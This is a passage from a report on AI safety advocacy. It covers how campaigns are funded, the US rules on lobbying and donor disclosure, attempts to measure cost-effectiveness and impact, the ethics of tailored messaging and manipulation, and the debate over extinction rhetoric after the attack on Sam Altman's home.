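| Open Philanthropy | Rational Animations | Animated videos | November 2021 | $285,000 |
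| Open Philanthropy | Rational Animations | Animated videos | May 2023 | $1,000,000 |
| Open Philanthropy | AI Safety Communications Centre | Help for journalists and AI safety groups | August 2023 | $288,000 |
| Open Philanthropy | Rational Animations | Animated videos over two years | February 2024 | $1,495,000 |
| FLI | Institute for Family Studies | "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" project | 2025 | $550,000 |
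| FLI | Faith Matters Foundation | Latter-day Saint voices on AI | 2025 | $174,000 |
| FLI | AI Narrative Project | Storytellers in mass media | Published May 2026 | $250,000 |

The Institute for Family Studies, which produced some of the main survey evidence on conservatives and AI, has also received money from a group campaigning for regulation. This funding is relevant when reading the surveys, though it does not make their results wrong.

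The Future of Life Institute also funded projects from several faiths. Its *2025 Grants* lists support for HITRECORD, which makes film and television, to produce digital content about AI.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, has also supported creators. According to the blog Winsome Marketing, the fund and MIRI together provided about 60% (about $480,000) of the $800,000 sought for a programme in which 100 creators would post daily about the dangers of AI. The blog does not give each funder's share.

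Manifund, a website where people propose projects and donors choose which to support, handles smaller sums. One of its grants paid Michaël Trazzi $2,000 a week to make TikTok videos about AI safety. Another proposal, *Gen-Z-focused multimedia project that will raise awareness of AI safety and x-risk*, requested $10,000 for filming, $8,000 for editing and $5,000 for paid promotion, among other costs.

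### The Future of Life Institute's spending

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million on grants to other charities and $5.8 million on marketing and communications, according to its *Financial Statements*. Its grants were $7.3 million in 2024, according to its *2024 FLI Audited Financials*.

One donor supplied 99% of the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) income in 2025. FLI's accounts do not name that donor, but they list $45.2 million in grants from the Lightcone Foundation, a nonprofit whose board includes FLI's executive director. On the *Finances* page of its website, FLI names Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, as its largest donor by far. Part of his 2021 gift serves as an endowment. Lightcone may hold that endowment, but FLI does not confirm this in either document.

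The Future of Life Institute (FLI) refuses money from AI companies. Vitalik Buterin gave it cryptocurrency tokens that he expected to bring in $10 million to $25 million, but they brought in about $500 million. FLI says he has no role in its decisions, and he has since distanced himself from the group, according to BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*. He objected that FLI had moved from a broad agenda on risks to humanity towards cultural and political advocacy about AI. His gift came without conditions, so he could not stop this change.

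The Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) creator programme is cheap by comparison. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that the programme had funded 30 projects since its launch the year before, and that FLI planned to spend $100,000 a month. If FLI spent that amount for 13 months, the projects received an average of about $43,000 each. Creators must disclose FLI's support. In September 2026, FLI's *Digital Media Accelerator* gave priority to videos about companies racing to replace people, harmful incidents and loss of control.

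The television and online campaign that FLI began in February 2026 costs far more. FLI may spend up to $8 million on it, more than it spent on all marketing and communications in 2025. Hardin wrote that FLI planned to begin with a six- or seven-figure sum in each of five states. According to Cardinal & Pine's *NC ad campaign calls for AI regulations to protect what's human* (2026), FLI is spending $1.2 million in North Carolina alone. That is as much as the creator programme would spend in a year.

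### What the law allows

In the United States, an organisation's legal form determines how it can spend this money and whether it must name its donors.

| Legal form | Elections | Lobbying | Public naming of donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity, or 501(c)(3), such as FLI | May not support or oppose candidates | Limited | Generally not required |
| Advocacy nonprofit, or 501(c)(4), such as Public First Action | Allowed if it is not the main activity | Unlimited | Generally not required |
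| Super PAC, such as Leading the Future | Unlimited spending, independent of candidates | Not its purpose | Required for donors of more than $200 a year |

Donors can deduct gifts to charities from their taxable income, but not gifts to the other two. In return, charities accept the tightest limits. Many choose a test that caps their lobbying spending based on their budget. Under this test, a charity that spends more than $17 million a year can spend at most $1 million on lobbying, including no more than $250,000 on urging the public to lobby.

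An ad generally counts towards the $250,000 limit only if it takes a position on specific legislation and encourages people to act on it. A charity can therefore spend millions on ads that call for "common-sense safety standards" without mentioning a bill. This may be one reason such requests are vague, though vague requests also offend fewer people.

When an advocacy nonprofit gives money to a super PAC, the super PAC's records usually name the nonprofit but not its donors, even if the records are complete. Charities can also help political groups get started, as the Center for AI Safety did with its loan to Humans First. Charities do not have to name their donors, but accounting rules require organisations to disclose large dealings with related bodies, which is why Lightcone appears in FLI's accounts.

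### What campaigns count as success

Campaigns usually report how much attention they received, because video platforms already count views. The Frame Fellowship, for example, chose 11 creators from more than 150 applicants. *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* calls the fellowship's first round a success based on the number of videos the fellows produced and the views they drew.

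Large totals can overstate how many people a campaign reached or how many took part. ControlAI (2026) lists 14 videos made with creators who have more than 20 million subscribers in total, but many subscribers will not have watched those videos. It also counts more than 160,000 messages to British and American lawmakers, which came from about 30,000 people, roughly five each.

A video with more views does not always prompt more action. According to a comment on *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a video by the small channel Siliconversations got about 80,000 views and led to more than 2,000 emails to representatives, or about one for every 40 views. A ControlAI collaboration with the much larger Rational Animations led to fewer emails. The Siliconversations video was entirely about sending an email, which may explain the difference. Its viewers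 may also have been more committed from the start.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that places articles about AI risk in newspapers and magazines, tries to measure how many people change their minds after seeing its material. Its founder wrote that, in surveys, an average of 22% of people did so about whether AI threatens humanity's existence. The founder multiplied rates like this by the estimated audience and concluded that the group had persuaded about 1.8 million people.

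That total is probably much too high. It relies mostly on circulation figures, which the founder admits may be generous, and most people who receive a newspaper skip most of its articles. If a tenth of the estimated audience read the articles, the total would be 180,000.

Campaigners most want signatures and laws, but few groups have any to report, and outside events affect these more than they affect other results. A funder that judged every grant by laws passed would reject most good projects along with the bad ones.

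### A cost-effectiveness estimate for video channels

In September 2025 Abramovitch and Chen, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, made the first detailed public attempt to compare the value of such videos. Marcus Abramovitch helps decide which projects Manifund supports, and Austin Chen works there. They wanted to do for AI safety what GiveWell, a charity evaluator, does for global health. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

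quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm.

Dividing the result by the cost in dollars gives a channel's cost-effectiveness. The three Qs are judgements:

- Qa is the value of the audience, where 1 is a person chosen at random from the whole world.
- Qf measures how well the video conveys an important message, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years.
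- Qm, from −1 to 1, is how closely the message matches what the evaluator wants people to hear.

Miles's own channel is the simplest example. Abramovitch and Chen estimated that people had watched it for 31.6 million minutes, assuming that the average viewer saw a third of each video. They put its cost at $1 million, or $100,000 a year for ten years, including the value of Miles's time. That makes 31.6 minutes per dollar. They gave the channel a combined quality weight of 12, almost entirely because of its audience, which brings the total to about 380 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar.

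They calculated that a dollar spent on YouTube ads buys about 8 minutes of viewing, before adjusting for quality, and that a dollar spent paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy about 10. By the same measure, Miles's channel did three to four times better. But creators who persuade people to watch voluntarily are hard to find, so more money would not necessarily produce more channels like his.

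Miles replied to the post with better figures. His grants totaled only about $300,000, and people had watched his channel for 46.4 million minutes. He estimated another 97.3 million minutes for AI videos he had made with Computerphile, a computer science channel.

| Figures used for Miles | Minutes watched | Cost | Quality-adjusted minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 31.6 million | $1 million | 380 |
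| His channel's actual watch time | 46.4 million | $1 million | 560 |
| With the Computerphile videos | 143.7 million | $1 million | 1,700 |
| With the Computerphile videos, counting only grants as costs | 143.7 million | $300,000 | 5,700 |

The highest figure is 15 times the lowest, though every row uses the same quality weight. Counting only grants is too generous because it leaves out Miles's unpaid time and Computerphile's expenses. Adding the Computerphile videos without their production costs is also generous, but the original estimate was clearly too low.

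Changing the quality weights can reverse the ranking. After a dispute about the data, Trazzi put the watch time for his TikTok videos, which cost $26,000, at 4.15 million minutes. Abramovitch and Chen gave these videos a quality weight of about 0.1 because people scroll past short clips and learn little from them. Trazzi argued for about 1.0, pointing out that his most-watched clips lasted several minutes and that most of his viewers were over 35.

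| Quality weights | Miles, original estimate | Trazzi's TikTok videos |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 per dollar | 160 per dollar |
| Abramovitch and Chen's weights | 380 per dollar | 16 per dollar |
| Trazzi's weight for his own videos | 380 per dollar | 160 per dollar |

Trazzi is five times as cost-effective as Miles without weights, but Miles is more than 20 times as cost-effective as Trazzi once Abramovitch and Chen's weights are applied. Another commenter used the original data to rank ten channels by views per dollar, and put Trazzi's TikTok first and Miles near the bottom.

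Miles's high weight came from a narrow group. Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety creators they watched, most of them at Mox, an event space in San Francisco, or at a local social gathering. They all mentioned Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of him. This is decent evidence that Miles recruits researchers, but not that he persuades voters or lawmakers, so a campaign aimed at Iowa voters should give his technical audience a much lower weight.

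The weight given to the message depends even more on the evaluator. In Abramovitch and Chen's example, an evaluator who mainly wants viewers to take jobs in AI safety gives a video calling for a pause half the credit. PauseAI would presumably favor that video. A ranking like this can help a funder who has set a goal, but it can't show which goal is better.

Minutes are an imperfect measure too, because the first minute of a video may introduce someone to an idea while the hundredth adds little. One commenter would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long one, even though the second adds up to more minutes. Abramovitch replied that people seldom change careers because of a very short video. Drew Spartz, the creator of Species, suggested measuring influence by what sponsors pay, and said that short videos earn a tenth to a hundredth as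 much per view as long ones. But sponsors pay to reach people who might buy something, who may not be the viewers a political campaign needs.

Abramovitch and Chen deserve credit for publishing their data and inviting corrections, but Manifund had already funded several such videos, and Chen wrote that it might fund more. Mox later promoted a paid creator fellowship by promising "two hours of attention per dollar we spend", although nobody had yet shown what viewers did after watching.

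### Why credit is hard to assign

Some of what a grant appears to achieve would have happened without it. The Frame fellows were already creators, and some might have made videos about AI anyway. The organisers could have shortlisted 30 applicants, chosen 11 by lottery and compared what the two groups posted over the next few months. The groups would be too small to detect a modest difference, but the comparison could show whether the rejected applicants made almost as many AI videos as the fellows.

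When several groups work towards the same result, each can claim it. ControlAI writes that its work "led to a series of hearings" on superintelligence in Canada's Parliament. Staff from MIRI and FLI testified too, so their funders could also count the hearings as a success. If a hearing had a 90% chance of happening with all three groups involved and an 80% chance without ControlAI, then ControlAI added only ten percentage points. If the hearing needed all three groups, each could truthfully say that it would not have happened without them, but a donor who added up their reports would count three hearings instead of one. Asking the committee's members and staff who first suggested the subject would help to divide the credit.

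Campaigners also tend to evaluate themselves. ControlAI wrote its own impact report, and even the outside comparison of its record in Britain came from a member of a group that ControlAI's staff helped found. Campaigners know their work best, but they choose which results to report and need those results to raise money.

Leaving out failed channels may distort these estimates most. Abramovitch found some of his channels by asking people to name AI safety creators, which misses channels nobody remembers. A commenter who reviews grants pointed out that judging whether videos are a good use of money requires counting the efforts that collapsed. Suppose a funder gives $100,000 to each of ten channels. Two of them reach 20 million viewer-minutes each, and the other eight reach almost nobody. Counting only the two successes gives 200 viewer-minutes per dollar, but the funder's average across all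 ten is about 40.

Funders could fix this more easily than anyone else, because they know every project they paid for. They could publish a yearly list of all their grants, including projects that stopped early, with each grant's amount, original goal and outcome.

### What a useful test would cost

Suppose a funder wants to know whether a video raises support for compulsory safety tests by two points. In a survey experiment where one group watches the video and a second watches an unrelated one, the number of people needed in each group is

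n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the share who support the tests without seeing the video and d is the effect. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of mistaking chance for an effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If half of people already support the tests, p is 0.5 and d is 0.02, so each group needs about 9,800 people. At the $2.50 per participant that Hewitt and colleagues used for ad testing, 19,600 people would cost about $49,000.

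A better version would ask people's opinions before they watch and again a month later. If the correlation between a person's two answers is 0.7, adjusting for the first answer reduces the number of participants needed by about half, to 5,000 per group. Some people will drop out, so the researchers might recruit 13,300 to have 10,000 left after a month. At an assumed $5 for the first session and $2.50 for the second, paying participants would cost about $92,000. An independent researcher would add about $30,000, for a total of roughly $120,000.

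| Project | Budget | Test as a share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| FLI's five-state advertising campaign | Up to $8 million | From 1.5% |
| Rational Animations' 2024 grant | $1.5 million | 8% |
| Institute for Family Studies' grant | $550,000 | 22% |
| An average project in FLI's creator programme | About $43,000 | About 280% |

The test is affordable for large projects but not worthwhile for a single small one. FLI could instead show each of the 5,000 people in the first group one of ten videos from its creator programme, chosen at random. This would measure the videos' average effect for about a tenth of the programme's planned annual budget, though it could not reliably identify the best video. FLI should let someone else run the test, and should commit beforehand to publishing the result even if it is disappointing.

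The result would also let funders estimate the cost per person persuaded, which is more useful than the cost per minute. 80,000 Hours spent about $126,000 on its *AI 2027* video. If a million people watched enough of it to be affected, and it raised their support for safety tests by two percentage points, it would have persuaded 20,000 people at about $6 each. The margin of error on that effect would be about 1.4 points, so the cost could plausibly be from $4 to $21 per person. If only 200,000 people watched enough to be affected, a two-point effect would cost about $32 per person.

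## Is it honest to tell different groups different things?

Tailoring a message is honest when each group hears something true and would not feel deceived if it learned what the campaign tells other groups. A campaigner who believes that AI threatens both jobs and human dignity can talk to a trade union about jobs and to a church about dignity without deceiving either. Other kinds of tailoring are harder to defend. The table lists four practices, starting with the easiest to defend.

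| Practice | Example | Is it honest? |
|---|---|---|
| Stressing some true reasons | A campaigner who worries about both jobs and extinction talks to a union only about jobs | Usually, unless the omission would change the union's mind |
| Arguing from the audience's beliefs | An atheist tells a congregation that superintelligence conflicts with its teaching on human dignity | Yes, if the atheist admits not sharing the teaching |
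| Hiding one's main aim or backers | A group that wants to ban superintelligence poses as a parents' group interested only in chatbots | Rarely |
| Saying what one believes to be false | A campaigner tells young workers that AI will take most of their jobs within five years, while privately doubting it | No |

Real campaigns are harder to classify. Geoffrey Miller, an agnostic, warned religious conservatives about a false god, which is fair if his listeners knew he did not share their faith. Critics accused Humans First of astroturfing, that is, of hiding its backers. Blue Rose's script about AI eliminating 75% of jobs is a lie only if its writers disbelieved the figure. If they failed to check it, they were careless, and viewers could end up just as misinformed.

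### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion, but they disagree about how to define it. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) describes two tactics that AI campaigners could also use. In its example, Irving has failed to change Tonya's mind with reasons. He might instead exaggerate the advantages of what he wants her to do, or draw her attention to something she fears about her own plan and heighten that fear.

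One influential view is that manipulation is hidden influence. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence people's decisions by exploiting their weaknesses as decision-makers. They think its deepest harm is to autonomy, people's ability to make their own choices. Their companion paper, *Online Manipulation* (2019), begins with a report that Facebook let advertisers target teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless" and "insecure".

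On this view, microtargeting is more suspect than a speech. People in a church know that a visiting speaker has chosen arguments for churchgoers. A mother who sees an ad about chatbots and suicide usually doesn't know that a campaign showed it to her because her browsing suggested she was anxious about her son.

But some manipulation is easy to see. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) discusses the "Daisy" ad from the 1964 US presidential election, in which a small child counts petals just before a nuclear explosion. The ad insinuated that Barry Goldwater was likely to start a nuclear war. It appealed openly to fear, yet people often cite it as a classic case of manipulation.

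Noggle's own theory handles such cases better. As *Interpersonal Manipulation* summarises it, manipulation is a kind of trickery in which the manipulator tries to make someone believe, want or feel something that the manipulator considers a mistake. A film that terrifies viewers about extinction is therefore manipulative if its makers privately think the danger is remote, but not if they think that much fear is justified.

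The drawback of this theory is that sincere people can be wrong. A campaigner who honestly overestimates the danger does not manipulate the audience, but still leaves them more frightened than they should be. Campaigners therefore need to check their evidence as well as believe what they say.

Manipulation can work through pressure as well as trickery, and *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) treats the two as one phenomenon. Noggle mentions "social proof", a tactic that exploits people's tendency to follow the crowd. ControlAI benefited from this tendency when early signatures made other parliamentarians more willing to sign. That seems acceptable, because a colleague's signature is evidence that a position is respectable. It would not be acceptable to imply that the colleague supported more than the text said.

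Campaigners cannot justify every omission by saying that all messages leave something out. A 30-second ad has to omit many facts, but a campaigner who omits one because it would change viewers' minds is responsible for that choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example to answer a similar defence of "nudges", which steer people's choices without forcing them. A man on a crowded train cannot avoid bumping into other passengers, but that does not entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door to make the rival late for an interview.

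In his 1997 essay *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, the philosopher John Rawls allowed people to argue from beliefs they don't hold, under certain conditions. He called this "reasoning from conjecture". The speaker tries to show that what the listener seems to believe supports a shared political position. Rawls required the speaker to be sincere, not to manipulate, and not to pretend to share the listener's beliefs.

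Rawls was mainly thinking of people who doubted that their faith allowed them to support a constitutional democracy, so applying his idea to AI stretches it. Campaigners can still use it as a rule. For example, an atheist could tell a congregation that she doesn't share its faith, but that anyone who believes God made people in his image has a reason to oppose machines meant to replace them.

### Leading with jobs when the real fear is extinction

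A harder case is the campaigner who fears extinction above all but talks to the public about jobs or children. There are good reasons to do this. Lost jobs and harm to children are serious, and a person can care about them while fearing something worse. People often support the same law for different reasons, and nobody expects them to begin with the one that matters most. An argument about superintelligence also takes longer to explain than most ads allow. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that some videos backed by safety groups leave out the direst forecasts and cover subjects such as how quickly AI is improving. Viewers can learn something true from these videos.

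A campaigner who argues that almost any effective message is justified if humanity's survival is at stake could justify lying in the same way. The argument also depends on the campaigner being right about the danger, and the public should be able to judge that for itself.

People may stop trusting a campaign if they discover that it hid its main concern. A parent who joins a campaign about chatbots, then learns that its organisers mainly want to stop superintelligence, may wonder whether they ever cared about her child. The campaign's opponents would have an incentive to tell her. Campaigners can reply that emphasising one issue, such as jobs, is different from hiding the others. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), for example, ran ads about work and family while its chief executive spoke publicly about risks to humanity.

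The people a campaign wins over may also want remedies, such as retraining, that do nothing about superintelligence. If campaigners then present those people's support as a mandate for a ban, they are claiming consent that was never given. Noggle's examples of political manipulation include a candidate who hides a plan to support a policy that most voters oppose. He argues that manipulation is a serious problem for democracies because it appears to undermine the consent that makes their governments legitimate.

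Campaigners can avoid this problem by asking only for policies that their argument supports. For example, harm to children is a good reason to test chatbots before release, but not to ban a system that no child would use.

The moral objection is that concealment treats people merely as means, which Immanuel Kant held is wrong because people are ends in themselves. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle argues that any ethics built on this idea should include an account of manipulation. The objection applies especially to bereaved parents such as Megan Garcia, whose stories can be so persuasive. A campaign would be using a parent if it wanted her story only to win a law about something else and did not tell her, but not if she knew its wider aims and wanted to help anyway.

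A campaigner who argues for an AI law by citing jobs or children can test whether that argument is a pretext by asking whether the law would be worth passing even if AI could never cause extinction. If it would, those are real reasons for the law, and leading with them is honest as long as the campaigner admits to fearing extinction when asked.

### ControlAI's rule

At ControlAI, García Martínez follows a stricter rule: "Don't make arguments others can't repeat." García Martínez argues that campaigners who change the message to please one party lose the chance to convince that party of the real problem, and also lose its trust, because the inconsistency will become obvious. ControlAI kept the word "extinction" in its statement against the advice of MPs and staff, which fits this rule. García Martínez believed that leading experts saw the risk that way, and did not want to alter their message.

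To apply the rule to any message, a campaigner can imagine every other audience reading it. The message is dishonest if those readers would find that it and another version cannot both be true, or that it hides something they needed to know. A group would fail this test if it told conservatives that its bill created no new regulator and told progressives that the bill created a powerful one. Many progressives would dislike Van Beek's plea to "protect the presidency", and some would find Miller's comparison of AI systems with immigrants offensive, but neither reaction proves that the message is dishonest.

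FLI's two messages are mostly honest. It asked the White House for a moratorium on systems that might escape human control, and in its ads it asked for "common-sense safety standards". FLI wants much more than the ads suggest, but the two requests do not contradict each other, and FLI publishes its larger demands. An ad like this is most candid when it sends viewers to a page that states those demands.

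ControlAI has to be careful as its requests change. Its British statement asks for binding regulation, but García Martínez writes that conversations with parliamentarians later focused more on prohibition. An MP who signed the milder statement could reasonably object if ControlAI counted that signature as support for a ban. More than 70 parliamentarians backed a ban in September 2026 in a separate appeal, which kept the two commitments distinct.

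A campaign can follow this rule and still lie, as long as it tells everyone the same lie. Outsiders also cannot compare what a lobbyist says in two private meetings. A campaign could make the rule easier to enforce by publishing all its ads, scripts and briefing notes in one place, labelled by intended audience, so that journalists and opponents could look for contradictions.

### Paid creators and young audiences

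Viewers also need to know who is paying for a message. The US Federal Trade Commission's endorsement guides tell creators to clearly disclose any payment or other connection that could affect how much viewers trust a recommendation. But the commission regulates commerce and has little power over genuine nonprofits, so a video that asks people to support an AI law and sells nothing probably falls outside its rules. Super PACs must report their spending on creators, but federal election rules do not specifically require paid influencers to label political posts.

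The UK advertising code requires ads to be easy to recognise, and it covers paid ads for causes as well as products. It exempts ads that mainly aim to influence voters in elections or referendums. The Advertising Standards Authority generally treats a creator's post as an ad if the sponsor pays for it and has some control over the content. If ControlAI paid for a video and had to approve the script, the code would probably apply. It might not apply to a video funded by a grant that left the creator free to say anything.

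Campaigns should therefore disclose more than the law demands. FLI requires the creators it funds to disclose its support, and YouTube requires creators to mark videos that contain paid promotion. The Frame Fellowship is a less clear case. It required most of a fellow's output to be about AI, but that did not mean a sponsor had bought any particular video. Viewers might still want to know that a creator made a video while in a programme run by people who worry about AI.

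Disclosure may not make a message less persuasive. Carrella and colleagues found that warning people about microtargeting did not remove the advantage of ads matched to them. Viewers are still entitled to know who is trying to persuade them.

Campaigners owe children more protection than they owe adults, because children have less experience of persuasion. The UK's advertising code forbids exploiting the credulity, loyalty, vulnerability or inexperience of people under 16. A campaign against manipulative chatbots would be hypocritical if it used personal data to find lonely teenagers and frighten them.

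Using children to persuade their parents raises a related problem, because it takes advantage of the affection between them. A school lesson that explains several views and lets students decide whether to mention them at home is easier to defend than a script for changing a parent's mind. Campaigners who tell the stories of teenagers who died by suicide, such as Adam Raine, need to be especially careful, because detailed accounts can lead vulnerable people to imitate the act. Guidelines for journalists advise leaving out the method and saying where to find help.

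### Do frightening messages cause harm?

There is little direct evidence on whether warnings about AI cause lasting distress. Climate change offers a partial comparison. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues published a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, and more than 45% said their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives. The survey cannot show how much of this distress came from campaigns and how much from floods, fires or the news.

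Campaigners use frightening messages because they often persuade people. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of more than 100 papers and found that appeals to fear tended to change attitudes, intentions and behaviour. They worked better when they told people how to avoid the danger. Many of these studies were about health risks, which people can often reduce by acting alone. Nobody can reduce the risk from superintelligence that way, so a warning about it may frighten people without giving them much to do. In Johanna's study, readers also found the most frightening article less credible.

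At a Frame Fellowship event, Jeffrey Ladish, who founded the AI safety nonprofit Palisade Research, described telling strangers in bars and airports, "I think we might all die." Drew Spartz said telling stories about AI disaster evokes "the most primal caveman emotion," The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Ladish's remark may upset people, but he is saying what he believes, and they can question him about it. Spartz's is more troubling because he recommends a format for its emotional effect, whether or not the story is likely. But a story can help people understand a danger they would otherwise find too abstract.

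The UK code is a reasonable standard even for videos it does not cover. Under the code, ads must not cause fear or distress without a justifiable reason, and any justified fear must not be excessive. Advertisers also must not use a shocking claim merely to attract attention. Spartz's decision to put "murder" in the title of a video that had flopped is questionable by this standard, even though the detail came from a research paper.

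### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It injured nobody. Prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, with attempted murder, and he pleaded not guilty. Federal officials said he was carrying a document about humanity's "impending extinction" and killing Altman, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). His lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, as ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears in court* (2026) reported in July.

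Supporters of the industry quickly blamed people who warn of extinction. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, wrote that "doomers" should look at "what they have helped incite". In *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*, Angelo (2026) reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called some of the conversation about AI irresponsible and said that such ideas "do have consequences". TechRadar's *Sam Altman’s weekend* reported that Altman mentioned a recent "incendiary article" about him and wrote that "words have power too".

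But leaders of AI companies had used the same language. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* points out that Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He also signed the 2023 extinction statement. Platformer's columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, condemns the attack but doubts that people should calm down if the danger is as great as Altman once said. If warnings of extinction helped cause the attack, the industry's own warnings may have contributed too.

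Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, criticises company leaders for this reason. Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, argues that people who expect an apocalypse may become more willing to support or commit extreme acts. He compares fears about AI with the apocalyptic beliefs of the Islamic State and with the manifesto of Ted Kaczynski, who spent nearly 20 years bombing people he associated with modern technology. These comparisons make the worry plausible, but they do not measure the effect of warnings about AI. The Islamic State and Kaczynski also endorsed violence, while the main AI safety groups condemn it. For example, the Future of Life Institute called the attack on Sam Altman's home "despicable and utterly indefensible" on the day it happened (*FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home*, 2026).

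PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says the suspect had posted 34 messages on its public Discord server over about two years. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators warned him about one ambiguous message. He had no role in the group and attended none of its events. PauseAI argues that peaceful movements give frightened people something constructive to do, and that isolated people without such an outlet are more dangerous, but nobody has tested this claim either.

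One attack is not enough evidence to show whether warnings of extinction cause violence. The document suggests that fear of extinction was part of the attacker's motive, if prosecutors are right about who wrote it and why. But illness could explain why he turned to violence when many others who heard the same warnings did not, though his lawyer has a reason to emphasise illness.

Violence over AI also comes from people with concerns other than extinction. Days before the attack, someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre and who found a note reading "No data centers". The Bridging Divides Initiative, a research group at Princeton University, counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centres.

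Even if a warning contributed to an attack, that would not make the warning false or wrong to give. People need to hear about serious dangers to decide what to do about them. *You can't trust violence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls it a double standard to blame those who raise awareness of AI risk for other people's violence. Still, campaigners can foresee that a few listeners will be unstable and can choose their words with that in mind. Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risks, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that blaming the safety community was inappropriate but that preventing radicalisation needed "to be an active, ongoing effort".

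In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, the newsletter writer thezvi, who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone, wants campaigners to stop calling AI developers "murderers" or "evil" and to stop saying that AI companies brought violence on themselves. But he thinks people who believe that superintelligence would kill everyone should say so. Campaigners who follow this advice may get less attention, since stories about enemies spread easily, as *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* notes. By thezvi's standard, the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is acceptable because it describes a consequence, while Miller's call to treat AI developers as traitors is harder to defend because it singles out people for punishment.
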